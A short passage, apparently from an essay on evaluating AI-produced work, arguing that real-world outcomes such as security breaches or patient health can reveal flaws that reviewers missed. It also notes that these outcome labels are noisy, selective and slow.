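The last reply is to wait for real-world results. An attack may expose a security flaw that both the tests and the reviewers missed, and a patient's later health may show that a medical recommendation was bad. These results don't depend on anyone's ability to judge the item in advance. But they are also outcome labels, with their own noise and mismatch, and they exist only for the items that people chose to use. They are also slow. If it takes six months to learn whether a code change caused trouble, the team will probably have replaced the policy that wrote it.
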